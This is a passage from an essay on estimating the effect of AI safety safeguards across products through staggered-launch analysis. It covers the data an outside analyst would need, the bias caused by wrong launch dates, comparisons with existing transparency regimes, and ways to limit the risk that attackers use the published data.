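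The lapse also shows that a safeguard's official launch date can be wrong. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 hadn't considered these platforms, and Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely. Suppose a company's records list three products as covered, and the measure lowers harm by 5 per 10,000 wherever it runs. If it isn't running in one of them, the estimated average effect is about −3.3 per 10,000, a third weaker than the true effect. An analyst should therefore take each start date from logs of the safeguard in operation and treat the announcement as a separate event.

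### What an outsider would need

A company wouldn't have to publish any conversations for an outsider to run a staggered analysis. For 20 products over 24 months, the main table would have 480 rows, one for each product and month. The outsider would need the following information:

| Data for each product | Why the analysis needs it |
|---|---|
| Monthly conversations, users, and harmful outcomes in a random sample, with attempted and completed harm counted separately | Gives the harm rate and its sampling error, and shows whether the denominator changed |
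| The same figures for products without the measure, and for those the company later closed | Provides comparisons and prevents closures from distorting the averages |
| The dates when the measure was announced, started running and stopped, with the share of traffic it covered | Identifies which product-months were treated |
| The reason for each launch date, with a list of earlier incidents | Shows whether the company was reacting to a spike |
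| Dates of new models, other filters, age checks and changes in who has access | Separates the measure from changes made at the same time |
| The detector's version and cutoff, with its error rates in each product and period | Allows the analyst to correct the measured rates |
| Which products share models, filters and users, and how often blocked users turn to another product | Determines which products are independent and how much harm has moved |

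The data should start well before the first launch and include at least one product that doesn't receive the safety measure during the period of interest. If the company randomized the launch order, it should publish the order originally drawn as well as the actual launch dates.

Existing transparency rules don't produce such a table. Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms report their moderation decisions in the EU to a public database, but Cerulli and colleagues point out that the database omits the moderated content and what happened before and after each decision. Community Notes comes closer because X publishes the programme's full history of notes and ratings, along with its scoring code, so Alimohammadi and colleagues could reconstruct volunteers' viewpoints without the company's help.

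Companies could object that attackers would use such a table to find products that lack a safeguard. Publishing it some months after the last launch would avoid most of that risk. For a product that will never get the measure, the company could give the figures to an independent auditor, who would publish the estimate and the method but keep the product's name confidential. Monthly conversation totals are also commercially sensitive, so a company could instead publish each product's share of the total, which is enough to weight the average effect by use.
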